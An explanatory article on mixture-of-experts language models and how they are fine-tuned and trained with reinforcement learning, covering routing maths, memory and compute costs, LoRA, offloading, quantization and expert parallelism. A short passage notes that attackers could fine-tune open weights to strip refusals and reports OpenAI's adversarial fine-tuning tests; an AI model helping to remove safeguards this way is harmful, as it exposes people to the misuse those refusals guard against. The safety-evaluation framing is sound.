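# Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on open-weight mixture-of-experts models

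## What a mixture-of-experts model is and how it is adapted

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of input. Most large language models with openly published weights now have this design. Weights, or parameters, are the learned numbers that determine what a model computes. When a developer publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can run the model or train it further, either to teach it a task or a specialist field or to study how training changes its behaviour. This further training is called adaptation.

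Language models process text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then transforms each token on its own. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so enlarging the feed-forward part increases the computation for every token. A mixture-of-experts model, also called a sparse model, replaces the single feed-forward network with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router, a small learned matrix that scores the experts and selects a few for each token.

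The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) covers a family of dense and sparse models from Alibaba. In the developer's own benchmarks, the sparse base models performed about as well as dense ones trained on the same data while using a fifth as many parameters per token. This saves computation but not memory, since the idle experts still take up memory.

### One token through one layer

Let $x$ be the vector that represents a token when it reaches the layer, $M$ the number of experts and $k$ the number that run. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, write out the form that the Qwen3 models use. The router first multiplies $x$ by its matrix $W_r$, which gives one score per expert:

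$$s = xW_r$$

It keeps the $k$ highest scores. A mask $I$ records the choice, with a 1 for each selected expert and a 0 for the rest:

$$I = \mathrm{TopKMask}(s, k)$$

A softmax over the selected scores turns them into gate weights, positive numbers that sum to one:

$$g_i = \frac{I_i\, e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} I_j\, e^{s_j}}$$

The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the experts $E_i$ return:

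$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

An expert outside the top $k$ has a gate weight of zero, so the software doesn't have to run it, and all the saved computation comes from skipping these experts.

Suppose a layer has four experts and $k = 2$, and the router gives a token the scores 2.0, 0.9, 1.0 and −1.0. Experts 1 and 3 have the two highest scores, so the mask is (1, 0, 1, 0). Since $e^{2.0} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{1.0} \approx 2.72$, the gate weights are 7.39/10.11 ≈ 0.73 for expert 1 and 2.72/10.11 ≈ 0.27 for expert 3. Real token vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If expert 1 returns (4, 0) and expert 3 returns (0, 2), the output is 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2) = (2.92, 0.54).

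Expert 2 contributes nothing, although its score was only 0.1 below expert 3's. A slightly different score would have selected expert 2 instead of expert 3 and changed the output abruptly, which matters a lot in reinforcement learning.

Each of the 94 layers in the largest Qwen3 model has its own router and experts, so a token goes through 94 separate selections. In *Mixture-of-Experts*, ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) explain that experts' roles emerge in training and nobody assigns them, and they warn against assuming that one expert handles code and another law. For each type of input (audio, video or text), they compared the sets of experts that a multimodal Qwen3 model used across 13 topics. In the first 28 layers, the sets hardly changed with the topic (an average similarity of 0.97, where 1 means identical sets). The topic made a clear difference only in the later layers.

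Models differ mostly in how they turn scores into gate weights. Some apply the softmax to all the scores before selecting experts, and as ElKady and colleagues point out, the selected gates then sum to less than one. In the example above, the gates would be 0.57 and 0.21, and the output would shrink by about a fifth because the rest of the weight went to experts that never ran. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) specifies a softmax over only the selected scores, as in the formulas above.

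DeepSeek-V3 instead passes each score through a sigmoid, which squeezes it to between 0 and 1, and divides the result by the sum over the selected experts (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). The same two scores would give 0.55 and 0.45, a much flatter split. To balance the load, it also adds a bias to each expert's score, but only when selecting experts.

According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the successor replaces the sigmoid with a different function and, in the first several layers, uses a fixed hash of the token's ID to select each token's experts. Fine-tuning cannot change the selection in those layers. The basic design is the same, but code or findings that depend on one model's gates may not transfer to another's.

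Many models also have shared experts, which run for every token whatever the router selects. In DeepSeek-V3 their outputs enter the sum without a gate weight:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N_s} E^{\text{shared}}_i(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

where $N_s$ is the number of shared experts (one, in this case). *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains the reasoning. Knowledge that every token needs can sit in the part that always runs, and the other experts need not each hold a copy of it. The same line of DeepSeek models split large experts into many small ones, so that the router could combine more of them for the same computation. Whether shared experts are worth having is less clear. Qwen Team dropped them in Qwen3, after using them in the previous generation. The later Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has one again, as the architecture summary in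 *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) shows.

### Total and active parameters

A sparse model's total parameters are all the parameters it stores, and its active parameters are the ones it uses to process one token. Model names often include both counts. For example, Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active ones.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters, of which OpenAI counts 5.1 billion as active for each token. The feed-forward layers contain 114.7 billion parameters, attention has just under 1 billion, and the two matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens have 1.2 billion. Each token uses 4 of the 128 experts in a layer, so it uses one thirty-second of the feed-forward parameters, or about 3.6 billion. OpenAI also counts the attention parameters and the second token matrix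 as active, but not the first, which brings the total to 5.1 billion.

The table below compares three much-studied large models with the small Qwen3-30B-A3B and three newer releases. The exact size of Qwen3-30B-A3B is from *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026). Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its total size is from *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, and its layer design is from *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model faster. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October and, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance*, calls it the most powerful open-weight model from an American company.

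| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | k | Total | Active | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 (first 3 dense) | 256 + 1 shared | 8 | 671B | 37B | DeepSeek-AI |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 94 | 128 | 8 | 235B | 22B | Qwen Team |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 128 | 4 | 116.8B | 5.1B | OpenAI |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 30.5B | 3.3B | Qwen Team; *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* |
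| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | – | – | 1.6T | 49B | DeepSeek-AI |
| Kimi K3 | – | 896 + 2 shared | 16 | 2.8T | – | *Sovereign by necessity?*; *GC-MoE K3* |
| Muse Spark Open | – | – | – | 816B | 42B | Mint |

The share of parameters active for each token ranges from about 11% in Qwen3-30B-A3B down to 3% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It is always higher than the share of experts selected, because attention and any shared experts process every token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, selects 8 of 256 experts, about 3%, but uses 5.5% of its parameters. Kimi K3 is sparser and selects 16 of 896 experts, less than 2%.

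Much of the experimental work uses Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each of its experts has an internal width of 768, so the eight that run for each token amount to one dense feed-forward network of width 6,144. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* builds a dense model of exactly that shape, with 3.3 billion parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B therefore does roughly the same work per token as a 3.3-billion-parameter dense model, which is little enough compute to make experiments practical, though it stores nine times as many parameters. It differs from DeepSeek-V3 in having no shared expert, half as many experts per layer and a different gate formula, so results on it are only suggestive for DeepSeek-V3.

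### Fine-tuning, LoRA and reinforcement learning

The weights of these models have already been through several stages of training when someone downloads them. After pre-training its flagship model on general text, Qwen Team trained it with supervised learning on long chains of reasoning, then reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, then another supervised round and a final, more general round of reinforcement learning. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek-AI trained a separate specialist model for each field and then trained a single model to imitate them all. The DeepSeek-V4 report also calls these specialists "experts", but they are unrelated to the experts inside a layer. Further training by an outside user can undo parts of this earlier training.

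Supervised fine-tuning continues training on example prompts paired with the responses the trainer wants. At each position in a response, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, and each gradient step changes the weights to lower this loss. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, including those of the routers and all the experts. But an expert receives a gradient only from the tokens routed to it, whereas attention and the routers process every token, so some experts may hardly change on a narrow dataset.

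LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices beside them. For a frozen matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the adapted layer uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small, often between 8 and 64. (Most implementations also multiply $BA$ by a constant.) One expert matrix in Qwen3-30B-A3B measures 2,048 by 768 and holds 1,572,864 weights. At rank 16 its LoRA matrices hold 16 × (2,048 + 768) = 45,056, under 3% as many. But there are 128 experts in every layer, and a trainer has to decide whether to attach adapters to all of them or only to attention. QLoRA goes a step further and stores the frozen weights in about 4 bits each, which is how ElKady and colleagues fitted a 35-billion-parameter sparse model onto four GPUs for training.

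Reinforcement learning requires a way to score the model's responses, but no example responses. The model first generates one or more responses, called rollouts, to each prompt in a batch. A scorer then grades each rollout. For mathematics, it can check the final answer; for open-ended writing, it is usually another model. The grade becomes an advantage, a number that is positive if the rollout did better than expected and negative if it did worse. In GRPO, the method DeepSeek-AI uses, "expected" means the average grade of all the rollouts for the same prompt, including the one being compared. A gradient step then makes the tokens of rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those of rollouts with negative advantages less likely, and the loop repeats with the new weights.

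Usually, an inference engine such as SGLang generates the rollouts, and a separate training engine such as Megatron computes the gradients. Each engine has its own optimised code because generation produces text one token at a time for many prompts at once, whereas training processes finished sequences and has to hold gradients in memory. After an update, the training engine sends the new weights to the inference engine.

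Generating rollouts is slow, so trainers often take several gradient steps on each batch. Suppose a batch has 1,024 rollouts and the trainer takes eight steps on 128 rollouts each. The first step uses text from the current model. By the second, the weights have changed, so the remaining rollouts come from an earlier version of the model. The second and later steps are called off-policy updates, where "policy" is the field's usual word for the model as a source of actions, here tokens.

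The importance ratio corrects for this. It is the probability of a token under the policy in training, divided by its probability under the policy that generated it:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

Both probabilities depend on the prompt and on the tokens before $y_t$. If a token had a probability of 0.20 when the model generated it and has 0.26 now, the ratio is 1.3. PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, multiplies the token's advantage $\hat{A}_t$ by this ratio but limits how far the ratio can count:

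$$\min\left(w_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, a ratio of 1.3 is clipped to 1.2. The term is then constant, so it contributes no gradient for this token. This limits how far a single stale batch can move the model.

The inference engine generated the token, but in the version that Ma and colleagues describe, the training engine recalculates the old probability and uses its own figure in the denominator of the ratio. The two engines do not agree exactly because they add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order. The ratio therefore corrects for the change in weights but not for the gap between the engines. This gap is mostly small in a dense model, but in a sparse one the engines can select different experts for the same token.

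Researchers developed most of these methods on dense models, which leaves two questions about sparse ones. The first is how sparsity affects the compute and memory needed for adaptation, and the stability of training. The usual rules of thumb about hardware don't fit a model that stores 117 billion parameters but uses only 5 billion for each token. Training can also go wrong in the router, which dense models don't have.

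The second question is whether safety results from dense models still hold for sparse models. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the gpt-oss models to bypass refusals, and that it could not revoke access afterwards. It fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, a sparse model, as an attacker might, for biological and chemical tasks and for cyber tasks. Its safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold in both areas. This is some evidence of how capable an attacker could make the model, but not of how quickly ordinary fine-tuning weakens a sparse model's refusals, or whether the experts and the router affect that.

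## Memory and computation: total against active parameters

How easily someone outside OpenAI could repeat that kind of fine-tuning depends first on hardware. The memory needed to train a sparse model depends on its total parameters, while the arithmetic per token depends on its active parameters. Because the total is much larger, memory is usually the obstacle.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Most fine-tuning uses Adam, an optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into weight changes). For each parameter, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, called moments, and uses them to set that parameter's step size.

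Training also usually runs in mixed precision. The GPU does most of its arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, which is faster, but the optimizer keeps a master copy of every weight in 32 bits so that the tiny steps of fine-tuning accumulate. In BF16, the most common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1.

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counts 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the 16-bit weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the master copy of the weight and 4 for each of the optimizer's two moments.

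$$2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 \text{ bytes}$$

A dense model of 1.5 billion parameters, for example, has weights that take 3 GB and a training state that takes 24 GB, or 16 bytes per parameter. For a sparse model, the same calculation uses the total parameters, because the next token may need an expert that this one skipped, and each expert's moments have to carry over from one step to the next. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on the company's training software, confirms that the weights, gradients and optimizer state of every expert have to stay in memory. The exact figure varies a little with the software. Megatron Core, for instance, uses 18 bytes per parameter because it keeps gradients in 32 bits.

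DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters need 10.7 TB of training state at 16 bytes each. The H100, the data-centre GPU in many of these experiments, has 80 GB of memory, so the training state alone would fill 134 of them. A dense model of 37 billion parameters, which does about as much arithmetic per token, needs 0.6 TB and would fit on a single server with eight H100s.

### Six operations per active parameter

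In the forward pass, each weight that a token uses takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass costs twice as much, because it computes gradients for the layer's inputs as well as for its weights. The total is about six, so a run over $D$ tokens takes

$$C \approx 6\, N_{\text{active}}\, D$$

operations. Take a run of 100 million tokens, such as 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. For DeepSeek-V3 this is 6 × 37 billion × 100 million, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. If a GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second (400 TFLOP/s), the run takes about 15 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. Divided among the 134 GPUs that the training state would fill, that is seven minutes of work. Full fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3 needs a cluster for its memory, and the cluster then has very little to do.

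The formula leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with each other, which grows with the square of the sequence length. This part hardly matters at a few thousand tokens but dominates at half a million. *OOM* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) timed the layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at that length on an H100. The forward pass took 3.18 seconds for an attention layer and 0.105 seconds for a layer's experts.

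The table compares each of the three main models with two hypothetical dense models, one with the same number of active parameters and one with the same total number. The figures in brackets are the number of 80 GB GPUs that the state would fill. The GPU-hours are for 100 million tokens at 400 TFLOP/s.

| Model | Training state | State of a dense model of equal active size | GPU-hours | GPU-hours for a dense model of equal total size |
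|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.7 TB (134) | 0.59 TB (7.4) | 15 | 280 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 3.8 TB (47) | 0.35 TB (4.4) | 9 | 98 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.9 TB (23) | 0.08 TB (1.0) | 2 | 49 |

Neither comparison is quite fair, since the small dense model would be weaker than the sparse one and the large one probably stronger. Qwen Team found that its sparse models matched dense ones with about five times as many active parameters, which suggests comparing Qwen3-235B-A22B with a dense model of around 110 billion parameters. The dense model would need 1.8 TB of memory and 46 GPU-hours. So for about the same quality, the sparse model needs roughly twice the memory and a fifth of the computation. This is a rough estimate, because the five-to-one ratio comes from the developer's own benchmarks.

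### Activations

Training also requires memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs. Their size depends on the number of tokens in the batch, the number of layers and $k$, but not on the total number of experts.

According to the Megatron Core report, training DeepSeek-V3 in 16-bit precision on 256 GPUs would take 199.5 GB of memory per GPU, two and a half times what an H100 holds. Weights and gradients would take 36.4 GB, master copies and moments 32.1 GB, and activations 131 GB. The report counts 685 billion parameters because it includes an extra module that predicts more than one token ahead. The 32.1 GB agrees with the byte count above, since 256 times 32.1 GB is 8.2 TB, or 12 bytes per parameter. Weights and gradients take more than the simple sum suggests, partly because GPUs that divide the experts among themselves each keep a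 copy of the attention weights.

The usual way to reduce activation memory is recomputation, also called gradient checkpointing. The program discards activations after the forward pass and calculates them again when the backward pass needs them. Recomputing whole layers adds about a third to the computation, and in a sparse model it also repeats the exchange of tokens between GPUs. NVIDIA recomputes only the parts of each layer that take little computation, which saves 42.4 GB per GPU and adds less than 5% to the computation.

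Another saving is specific to mixtures of experts. Each expert applies a matrix $W_1$, a nonlinear function $\phi$ and a second matrix $W_2$, and the layer then multiplies the result by the gate weight $g_i$. Multiplying before the second matrix gives the same answer:

$$g_i\, W_2\,\phi(W_1 x) = W_2\,\big(g_i\,\phi(W_1 x)\big)$$

With the left-hand order, the program must keep every expert's output to compute the gradient of the gate weight. With the right-hand order, it can rebuild what it needs from numbers it stores anyway. This saves NVIDIA 26.3 GB per GPU without extra computation. Storing some activations in 8 bits saves about 16 GB more. Even if all three savings add up, about 115 GB per GPU remains. NVIDIA's H100 run of DeepSeek-V3 used 1,024 GPUs.

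### Why GPUs run below their rated speed

The assumed 400 TFLOP/s is optimistic. With all its optimisations switched on, NVIDIA measured 368 TFLOP/s (1,412 tokens per second) per H100 for DeepSeek-V3 and 320 TFLOP/s (2,132 tokens per second) per H100 for Qwen3-235B-A22B. At those speeds, 100 million tokens take 20 GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3 and 13 for Qwen3-235B-A22B.

DeepSeek-AI's original training run was about as fast. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it processed 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a variant of the H100. That is 1,475 tokens per second per GPU, or about 330 TFLOP/s by the six-operation rule. The H100's theoretical peak is about 990 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, so even specialist engineers reached a third of the peak or less.

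The Megatron Core report traces much of the loss to the experts' small size, which results in many matrix multiplications too small to occupy a whole GPU. Matrix multiplication takes up about 70% of the running time in Llama-3 405B, a dense model, but less than half in DeepSeek-V3. Sorting the tokens by expert adds about 9% to a layer's running time. The CPU also has to launch many more operations, and the GPU stands idle whenever the CPU falls behind. Uneven routing adds more delay, because GPUs with few tokens wait for those with many. NVIDIA forced the routing to be even in its benchmarks, so a real run would probably be slower. Sending tokens between GPUs also takes time.

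On a single GPU with ordinary software, the loss can be far greater. Yuki Maeda, an intern at Fixstars, fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b and the dense Qwen3-32B on one H100, using QLoRA and texts averaging 861 tokens. The H100 processed 9,200 texts an hour with Qwen3-32B but only 5,200 with gpt-oss-120b, although gpt-oss-120b uses less than a sixth as many parameters per token. By the six-operation rule, these rates work out to about 430 TFLOP/s for the dense model and 38 for the sparse one. Maeda's profiling showed that the H100 was often idle during the sparse run, waiting for the CPU.

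A workstation GPU with less than half the H100's rated speed processed 7,300 texts an hour with gpt-oss-120b. It was in a different machine with a different CPU, and its 96 GB of memory allowed a batch twice as large. At the H100's pace, 100 million tokens would take about 22 hours on one GPU instead of the two hours in the table, which would still be practical for a small team.

### Training fewer parameters, or storing them in fewer bits

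LoRA avoids most of the 16 bytes per parameter. Frozen weights need no gradients, master copies or moments, so each one takes 2 bytes, and only the small adapter matrices need the full 16. The frozen weights take up 1,342 GB for DeepSeek-V3, 470 GB for Qwen3-235B-A22B and 234 GB for gpt-oss-120b. QLoRA stores them in 4 bits, which reduces the totals to roughly 336, 118 and 58 GB. Adapters and activations take additional memory.

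The saving in computation is much smaller. Backpropagation still has to pass through the frozen layers to reach the adapters below them, so training skips only the gradients of the frozen weights, which account for about two of the six operations.

*Reversible Foundations* (2026) applies the same idea to a 120-billion-parameter sparse model. The model has more than 100 billion expert parameters, and Adam's moments for them would take about 800 GB. The training run instead keeps the experts compressed and trains low-rank adapters on them, which reduces the moments to about 18 GB.

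For gpt-oss-120b, the *Tutorial* from Unsloth, which makes a fine-tuning library, gives memory requirements of 65 GB for QLoRA and 210 GB for 16-bit LoRA. The 16-bit weights alone take 234 GB, so the LoRA figure looks too low, and anyone planning such a run should allow more. The QLoRA figure is plausible but tight. Maeda ran QLoRA with Unsloth's library on one 80 GB GPU, though he had to halve the batch size for the longer texts. In his runs, the library attached adapters only to the attention layers, and adapters on the experts would need more memory.

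Published figures for the other two models are harder to compare. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, the Megatron Core report gives 172 GB per GPU for one configuration that trains all the weights, which is more than the combined memory of two H100s. By the calculations above, 16-bit LoRA should fit on a server with eight H100s, which have 640 GB in total, and QLoRA should fit on two or three GPUs. DeepSeek-V3 does not fit on such a server even in its released 8-bit format, because the weights alone take about 671 GB, according to the cloud company Runpod.

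Full fine-tuning takes less memory if Adam's moments are stored in fewer bits. With 8-bit moments, each parameter needs 10 bytes, and DeepSeek-V3's training state shrinks from 10.7 to 6.7 TB. Megatron Core converts the stored moments to 32 bits for each update, then rounds them back to the lower precision. NVIDIA reports that 16-bit moments, which take half the memory of 32-bit ones, have a negligible effect on training.

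*Where Should Optimizer State Live?* (2026) goes further by keeping both of Adam's moments only for the dense parts of the model and storing a compressed summary for the experts. On a sparse model of 6.78 billion parameters, this cut the optimizer state by 97.4% and peak memory by 61%, with no loss of quality. The study is small and self-funded, and its sole author wants to repeat it on deeper models and with several random seeds.

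Optimizer memory doesn't matter much with LoRA. Unsloth's recipe includes an 8-bit optimizer, but Maeda's run trained only about 6 million parameters, whose optimizer moments take less than 50 MB even in 32 bits.

### Offloading to CPU memory

Offloading moves part of the training state to the server's CPU memory, which is cheaper than GPU memory and often much larger. This slows training because the CPU computes more slowly than the GPU, and transferring data to the GPU takes longer than reading it from the GPU's own memory.

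KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* describes LoRA fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3 with the attention layers on the GPUs and the experts stored and computed on the CPU. By the developers' measurements, this takes about 70 GB of GPU memory and 1.2 to 1.3 TB of CPU memory. Training raised accuracy on one set of multiple-choice medical questions from 58% to 79%. But it runs at 40 tokens per second, so 100 million tokens would take 29 days. The developers tested it on datasets of up to 20,000 examples, and it may be fast enough for datasets of that size.

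Yang and colleagues use the CPU mainly for storage. Their system keeps master copies of the weights and the optimizer moments in CPU memory, at 12 bytes per parameter, and copies each layer's weights to the GPUs when they are needed. The GPUs run the forward and backward passes, and the CPU updates the weights. If GPU memory is left over, the system keeps some experts there permanently, along with their optimizer state. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, this shortened a training step from 8.48 to 5.02 seconds.

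Yang and colleagues used the system to fully fine-tune Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on four H100s in a server with about 2 TB of CPU memory. Training used 1,612 GiB of that memory. By the 16-byte rule, the training state alone would fill 24 GPUs. They reached 10,900 tokens per second, so 100 million tokens would take about two and a half hours. Three other offloading systems ran out of CPU memory on the same server.

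This speed depends on large batches. Copying a layer's experts to a GPU takes the same time whether the batch has one token or a million, and the fastest run processed about a million tokens per step. At that batch size, a dataset of 100 million tokens gives only about 95 gradient steps, which may be too few for some tasks. With batches half that size, the speed was still 10,000 tokens per second.

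In the developers' own tests on the smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the system was 26 to 60 times as fast as a KTransformers version that computes the experts on the CPU. They also checked whether offloading harms the model. In three short runs, the loss on unseen text stayed within 0.11% of the loss from PyTorch's standard training method.

They did not test gpt-oss-120b, but it is slightly smaller than the model they trained, so a similar server should hold its state. Qwen3-235B-A22B would need at least 2.8 TB of CPU memory and DeepSeek-V3 about 8 TB.

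### Models released in 4 or 8 bits

OpenAI released the gpt-oss models with their feed-forward weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so MXFP4 stores weights in blocks of 32 and gives each block a shared scale. Including the scale, each weight takes an average of 4.25 bits. The 114.7 billion feed-forward parameters of gpt-oss-120b take up 61 GB, and the whole model fits on one H100.

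Ordinary gradient steps are usually too small to change weights in this format. Before scaling, its positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so a step of 0.001 from 1 would round back to 1. The same would happen in BF16, but the gaps here are dozens of times wider. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning gpt-oss for Accuracy and Performance with Quantization Aware Training* therefore recommends converting the model to 16 bits first, and most published examples do the same. NVIDIA also argues that training directly in 4 bits would save little, since fine-tuning uses far fewer tokens than pre-training. QLoRA avoids the problem because it never updates its 4-bit weights.

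Converting gpt-oss-120b to 16-bit increases the size of its weights from about 65 GB to 234 GB, so they need three GPUs instead of one. If the user then deploys the 16-bit version, it also needs the extra memory to run.

DeepSeek-V3 comes in FP8, an 8-bit format. Converting it to 16 bits doubles the weights from 671 to 1,342 GB and raises the number of GPUs needed to hold them from nine to seventeen. The conversion is needed mainly because many fine-tuning tools support only 16-bit training for this model, and KTransformers' LoRA runs use BF16. Training in FP8 is possible. DeepSeek-AI trained the model with FP8 for most operations and higher precision for some parts, as the survey *DeepSeek* (2025) describes, and NVIDIA's H100 run also used FP8. In full fine-tuning, FP8 weights save only one of the 16 bytes per parameter, since the master copy and the moments are unaffected. The larger gains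 from FP8 are in activation memory and speed.

### Quantization-aware training

A user who has fine-tuned gpt-oss in 16 bits can return it to MXFP4 with post-training quantization, which rounds every weight to the nearest available value. This is easy, but fine-tuning often changes weights by less than the gap between 4-bit values, so rounding can erase some of those changes.

Quantization-aware training prepares the model for the rounding. NVIDIA's workflow first converts the model to 16 bits and fine-tunes it as usual. A second, gentler round of training then simulates the 4-bit format. In the forward pass, the software rounds the weights to MXFP4 values, so the loss reflects the rounding errors. In the backward pass, it ignores the rounding and applies the gradient to the 16-bit weights. Over many steps, these weights move to values that still work well once rounded. A script then exports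 the model to MXFP4. NVIDIA found that skipping the ordinary fine-tuning gave lower accuracy.

LMSYS's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4*, written with NVIDIA's team, reports pass rates for the smaller gpt-oss-20b on two tasks: reasoning in languages other than English and answering harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse.

| Version of gpt-oss-20b | Reasoning in other languages | Answering harmless prompts |
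|---|---|---|
| Original (MXFP4) | 16% | 30% |
| Fine-tuned (BF16) | 99% | 98% |
| Fine-tuned, then rounded (MXFP4) | 89% | 59% |
| Fine-tuned, then quantization-aware training (MXFP4) | 100% | 97% |

In its own post, NVIDIA reports 98% on both tasks for the full workflow. It also reports that NVFP4, a newer 4-bit format for its latest GPUs, lowers validation loss by a further 2–3%.

On harmless prompts, rounding alone undid more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning, so a 16-bit model and its 4-bit copy can differ widely in what they refuse. A safety researcher who measures refusals after fine-tuning should therefore test the version that people will run. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only two tasks and one small model, and the figures come from the companies and developers behind the tools.

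Quantization-aware training does not reduce training memory, because the 16-bit weights stay in memory throughout. Training all the weights of gpt-oss-120b this way would still require about 1.9 TB of training state. For models above 100 billion parameters, LMSYS recommends software built for clusters, such as Megatron.

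## Spreading the experts over many GPUs

The simplest way to train a model on many GPUs is data parallelism, in which every GPU stores a complete copy of the model and processes different examples. The GPUs average their gradients before each update to keep the copies identical. This doesn't work when a copy is too big for one GPU, as the 16-bit versions of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B-A22B and gpt-oss-120b are. The training software then has to divide the model among the GPUs. It can either send the weights to the GPUs that need them (parameter sharding) or leave the experts in place and send the tokens to them (expert parallelism).

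### Moving the weights

Parameter sharding cuts each weight matrix into slices. Each GPU stores one slice, along with its gradients and optimizer state. The two common versions are Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP) in PyTorch and ZeRO-3 in Microsoft's DeepSpeed library, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same cycle for both. Just before a layer runs, the GPUs exchange slices, so that each of them briefly has the whole layer. Each GPU runs the layer on its own examples and then discards the slices it doesn't own. In the backward pass the GPUs gather the layer again, add up their gradients and keep only the part for their own slice. With $N$ GPUs, each one needs room for

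$$\text{weights per GPU} \approx \frac{\text{all weights}}{N} + \text{one complete layer}$$

A dense model uses every weight the GPUs gather on every token. In a sparse model, the GPUs gather all the experts in a layer, even though the router selects only some of them for each token. Each of DeepSeek-V3's 58 sparse layers has about 11 billion parameters, which take up 22 GB at 16 bits each. The GPUs gather these parameters again for every microbatch, the part of a batch that a GPU processes at once.

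*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of training MoE models on a server with eight B300 GPUs. The models had about 3.2 billion active parameters, and raising the number of experts from 8 to 128 increased the total from 4.6 to 47 billion. With a full copy of the model on every GPU, training ran out of memory at 64 experts. Sharding made the largest model fit, but training slowed as the total grew. Expert parallelism kept the GPUs at 42–44% of their peak speed at every model size. Each result comes from a single run with random routing, so small differences mean little.

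The gap also depends on batch size. Tao and colleagues compared sharding with full copies on a 19-billion-parameter model, without expert parallelism. At about 131,000 tokens per update, sharding reached 26% of peak speed and full copies 25%. At 4.2 million tokens, sharding reached 30% and full copies 41%. Full copies exchange gradients once per update, so a larger batch means more computation per exchange, while sharding gathers the weights again for each additional microbatch. Someone who fine-tunes with small batches may therefore lose little speed by sharding.

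### Moving the tokens

Expert parallelism gives each GPU a fixed set of experts. Take Qwen3-235B-A22B on a group of eight GPUs. Each GPU stores 16 of the 128 experts in every layer, plus its own copy of the attention weights and the router. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* divides the work in a layer into four stages:

1. Each GPU runs attention on its own sequences, and the router selects eight experts for each token.
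2. The GPU sorts its token vectors by expert and sends each one to the GPUs that store the selected experts. Every GPU sends to every other at the same time, in what engineers call an all-to-all exchange. This stage is the dispatch.
3. Each GPU now has tokens from the whole group and runs its 16 experts on them.
4. A second exchange, the combine, returns the outputs to the GPUs that the tokens came from. These restore the original order and add up the outputs, weighted by the gates.

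In the backward pass, gradients travel the same routes in reverse. The expert weights never move, and each GPU keeps expert gradients and optimizer state only for the experts it stores. The eight GPUs average their attention gradients, but not their expert gradients, because those belong to different experts. In a larger cluster with several such groups, GPUs average an expert's gradients only with other GPUs that store the same expert.

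The traffic is easy to estimate. A DeepSeek-V3 token is a vector of 7,168 numbers at 2 bytes each, and it goes to eight experts:

$$8 \times 7{,}168 \times 2 = 114{,}688 \text{ bytes}$$

Dispatch in one layer moves up to about 115 KB per token, and the return moves the same amount. The actual figure is slightly lower, since some of the selected experts may be on the token's own GPU. Over 58 layers, the forward pass moves about 13 MB per token, and the backward pass doubles the total.

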